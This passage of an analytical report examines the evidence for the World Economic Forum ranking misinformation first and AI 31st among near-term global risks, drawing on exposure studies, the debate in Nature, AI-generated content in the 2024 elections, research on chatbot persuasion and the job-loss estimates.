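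The report's treatment of AI makes the survey harder to interpret. Section 1.5 is in the chapter on the period to 2027, for which respondents ranked AI near the bottom. They ranked it much higher for the period to 2035, but the chapter on that period discusses AI mainly as an aid to biotechnology. The 2024 edition is more helpful on what respondents feared because it lists concerns they mentioned, including job losses, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn to do any task a human can), misinformation and bias.

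## Whether outside evidence supports the rankings

The Forum asked respondents how severe each risk would be on a global scale, so false information belongs in first place only if it would do more damage by 2027 than war, extreme weather and 30 other risks. Evidence that it harms some people isn't enough to show that. Even if the Forum's threshold for a global risk is read as low as 1% of the world's GDP or population, that is more than a trillion dollars of output a year, or over 80 million people. AI's 31st place is much easier to support, because it only requires 30 other risks to do more harm over the same two years.

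### How many people see false information

Untrustworthy sources make up a small part of what most Americans read and watch. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, reports that 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. With television included, fake news sites accounted for 0.1% of the American media diet. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

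A small minority of people see most misinformation. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Large totals can also be misleading. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before that election, but those posts made up only about one in every 25,000 items in Americans' news feeds.

Exposure to untrustworthy websites seems to have fallen in the United States. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* combined surveys with the browsing records of 1,069 American adults. A smaller share visited such sites than in 2016 or 2020, although those who did visited more often. AI-generated sites reached more people than before but made up a small fraction of the total. However, 56% of Americans thought the share of visitors had grown since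 2020, according to Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites* (2025).

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports the best test of what this exposure does. During the 2020 election, researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% in consenting users' feeds for several months. They found no measurable effect on many outcomes they had specified in advance. But typical users saw little of this content to begin with, so the cut removed few posts from their feeds. The experiment is therefore less informative about the minority who see a lot of it. It also couldn't test the effects of false stories that change how politicians behave.

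European figures look much higher. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* puts misinformation at about 20% of TikTok posts on public-interest topics, weighted by exposure, against 13% on Facebook and 11% on X. Science Feedback (2026) repeated the measurement in October 2025 with about 3.3 million posts from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and got consistent results.

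These figures are shares of posts about subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, so they don't contradict the American ones. If those subjects made up 5% of somebody's TikTok feed and 20% of the posts about them were misinformation, those posts would be 1% of the whole feed. A 20% rate is still bad for anyone who relies on TikTok for health advice.

Most of the American studies rate whole websites rather than individual articles and lack data from phone apps. Budak and colleagues also warn that little research covers countries outside the United States and Western Europe, and that the harm may be worse in those countries. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for or against a global ranking.

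### The dispute in *Nature*

Budak and colleagues published their review in *Nature* in June 2024. In the same issue, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Ecker, Tay and colleagues later argued in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024) that misinformation is fairly common under a reasonably broad definition and affects important beliefs and behaviours. David Rothschild, one of Budak's co-authors, defended his position in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), saying it was very rare for somebody to go to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites.

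Much of the disagreement is about what to count as misinformation. In 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but it implied without evidence that the vaccine had killed the doctor. The article became Facebook's most shared story of that quarter. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus report for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), treats the story as misinformation. Brendan Nyhan, another of Budak's co-authors, thinks that label isn't useful, according to an article from the Pulitzer Center.

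The size of the misinformation problem depends greatly on how misinformation is defined. Jennifer Allen and David Rand describe their study of vaccine hesitancy in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*. They found that misleading coverage of rare deaths after vaccination, much of it from reputable outlets, had nearly 50 times the impact of content that fact-checkers had flagged as false.

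This evidence may not apply to the Forum's survey, because the Forum's definition of misinformation covers false information and may exclude headlines that are accurate but misleading. The case that misinformation does great harm is stronger under a broader definition, but respondents may not have been scoring that broader risk.

By 2026 the debate had turned to causes. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that misinformation shouldn't be ignored but think that polarization and mistrust explain both why people believe it and why they act as they do. Suppose a mother who distrusts doctors reads an article claiming that vaccines cause autism and then refuses a vaccine for her child. On this view, she would probably have refused anyway. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that the effects run in both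 directions, so the article could also deepen her distrust. The key number is how many such parents would have accepted the vaccine if they had never seen the false claim, and it is very hard to measure.

Both sides' evidence points to small average effects on behaviour. The consensus report by Sander van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on what people intend to do. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek also worked on Ecker's rebuttal, so sceptics aren't the only ones who find small effects. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* reports an average correlation of 0.17 between belief and behaviour. Squared, that means differences in belief account for only about 3% of the differences in behaviour.

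### AI-made content in the 2024 elections

Many people expected generative AI to disrupt the elections of 2024, and there were some alarming incidents. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press. In Taiwan, deepfake videos promoted hoaxes about the outgoing president. Microsoft called a Chinese operation there the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election.

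*AI-pocalypse Now?*, Carr and Köhler's 2024 review for the Munich Security Conference, concluded that AI-enabled disinformation had been less common and less effective than widely expected. AI was more prominent in Pakistan, Indonesia and India, where campaigns used it to produce messages from their own candidates. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI.

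These reviews are fairly convincing about 2024, though fakes that spread in public are easier to count than those that circulate in private messages. They are weaker evidence about 2027, because the models have improved so much. Midway through 2024, Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* had already warned against a false sense of security.

### How far a chatbot can shift political opinions

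AI can also persuade people by talking to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that had been told which side to argue, and then rated it again. The researchers measured the model's effect by comparing these participants with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

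The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions by about 9 points. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted them by nearly 12. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. The models were much more persuasive when the researchers told them to use plenty of facts and evidence, but only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The researchers estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that roughly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

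The models' inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models are persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign could therefore change many minds with accurate but selective facts, which wouldn't count as misinformation in the Forum's survey.

Persuasive AI doesn't require a large company. The researchers took a small, freely available model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

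### From changed opinions to a global crisis

These are large effects for a short conversation, but a 9-point shift on an agreement scale doesn't mean 9% of people switch sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid their participants, and they doubt that people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life.

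Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters to have such a conversation, and on election day their views are still 4 points from where they started. The average shift across the electorate is 0.02 × 4, or 0.08 points, even before the other side uses the same tool. A government or company that controlled a popular chatbot could have a much larger effect, because people would already be using it. But nobody has shown that this has happened on a scale that would support the Forum article *Cognitive manipulation and AI will shape disinformation in 2026* (Singh and Jagolinzer, 2026), which says that advanced AI and synthetic media are driving "a systemic global crisis".

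Misinformation can cause severe harm even if its average effect is small. If ten million people see a false story about a stolen election and one in 100,000 turns violent, 100 people may storm a parliament. An opinion survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly include none of them.

A small change across a whole population can also matter. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study of 166 countries in which a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a two-percentage-point drop in the average vaccination rate. Something else may explain part of this correlation. But if the effect is real, it could help cause outbreaks of disease even by changing very few parents' decisions.

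Evidence like this justifies treating misinformation as a serious risk, particularly to health, but it doesn't show that misinformation will do more harm by 2027 than war or extreme weather.

### Misinformation as a cause of other risks

A better argument for first place is that misinformation makes other risks worse. Respondents to the 2025 survey named it among the risks most closely linked to armed conflict, according to a passage from the report quoted by IFLScience. It may also delay action on climate change. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites a meta-analysis in which climate conspiracy theories reduced trust in climate science and support for climate policy. It also cites an experiment in which misinformation made people less likely to sign a petition.

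*Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader danger, that some people spread falsehoods to make the public uncertain about what is true rather than to persuade anyone of a particular claim. Such uncertainty is close to the distrust of facts and authority in the Forum's definition, and it could make every problem that depends on public cooperation harder to solve.

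The objection is that this counts the same harm twice. War, extreme weather and societal polarization have their own entries in the survey, and Reason's *The World Economic Forum Is Begging You To Trust the Science* pointed out that polarization is closely linked to misinformation. If respondents include the deaths from a war in their scores for both war and misinformation, nobody can add the scores together or treat them as separate amounts of damage.

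Overlapping risks can still be ranked meaningfully, since two risks can share responsibility for the same deaths. But the ranking depends on how respondents divide that responsibility, and the Forum gave no instructions on how to do so. Suppose a war would kill 100,000 people and misinformation raises its probability from 20% to 22%. Expected deaths rise by 2,000, and only those 2,000 should be attributed to misinformation. A respondent who scores misinformation as though it caused all 100,000 deaths, because it can lead to war, will greatly overrate it.

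Misinformation can worsen other risks, but so can war and economic crises. War produces propaganda, and an economic crisis can make people more receptive to conspiracy theories. Misinformation's effect on other risks would justify ranking it first only if it worsened them more than they worsen one another.

### Critics and defenders of the ranking

Misinformation also ranked first among two-year risks in the 2024 edition, and most of the direct criticism dates from then. The statistician Nate Silver called the Forum's experts "idiots". Jacob Mchangama, who runs a free-speech research centre, called the ranking an example of "elite panic" in UnHerd's *Beware the WEF’s new misinformation panic* (2024), meaning that established authorities overreact when new technology lets more people speak in public. He accepted that false information can do real harm but worried more about the response. He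 wrote that governments passed 91 laws against false or misleading information between 2016 and 2022, and that some used them to arrest journalists.

Stephan Lewandowsky, Sander van der Linden and Andy Norman defended the Forum in the Scientific American article *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*. Before the pandemic, registered Republicans and Democrats in the United States died at equal rates. Once COVID-19 vaccines were widely available, excess deaths were up to 43% higher among Republicans, and the gap was largest in the least vaccinated counties. The three researchers blame the gap on false claims by Republican politicians and conservative television networks.

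The deaths make this the strongest evidence for the Forum's side, though the effect of false claims is hard to separate from that of party loyalty. Mchangama also argues that much misinformation comes from politicians and governments. If both sides are right about that, much of the danger has little to do with AI or anonymous accounts, and a government that restricts false speech may be one of the main sources of it.

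### Whether AI deserved 31st place

By early December 2026, no harm from AI had clearly reached the Forum's threshold for a global risk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026. These attacks can be disastrous for a hospital or a company, but a rise in them doesn't by itself amount to a loss of a significant proportion of global GDP. The growth in AI-made child abuse imagery is also terrible for its victims, but it doesn't meet the Forum's definition of a global risk.

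The job figures show how much depends on where the Forum would set its threshold. The employment estimate in the 2024 edition implies a net loss of 14 million jobs, equal to less than 0.2% of the world's population. The 83 million people who would need new work are about 1% of it. Either figure could be the right one to use, and AI was only one cause of the estimated job losses.

The entries also overlap. Cyber espionage and warfare ranked fifth over two years in the 2025 edition, and a respondent who expected a hostile state to use AI to break into power stations could have counted the harm there. AI's 31st place is easier to defend if it covers only the harms that no other entry does.

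The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that respondents were right to rank the risk low. If the chance of a disaster by the end of 2027 was 2%, it was unlikely to happen, but that chance could still justify a much higher rank if the disaster could kill enough people.

The growing concern about AI in the United Nations' survey doesn't directly contradict the Forum's ranking, because the UN grouped AI with other technologies and the Forum's respondents answered in autumn 2024, before the developments of the next two years.
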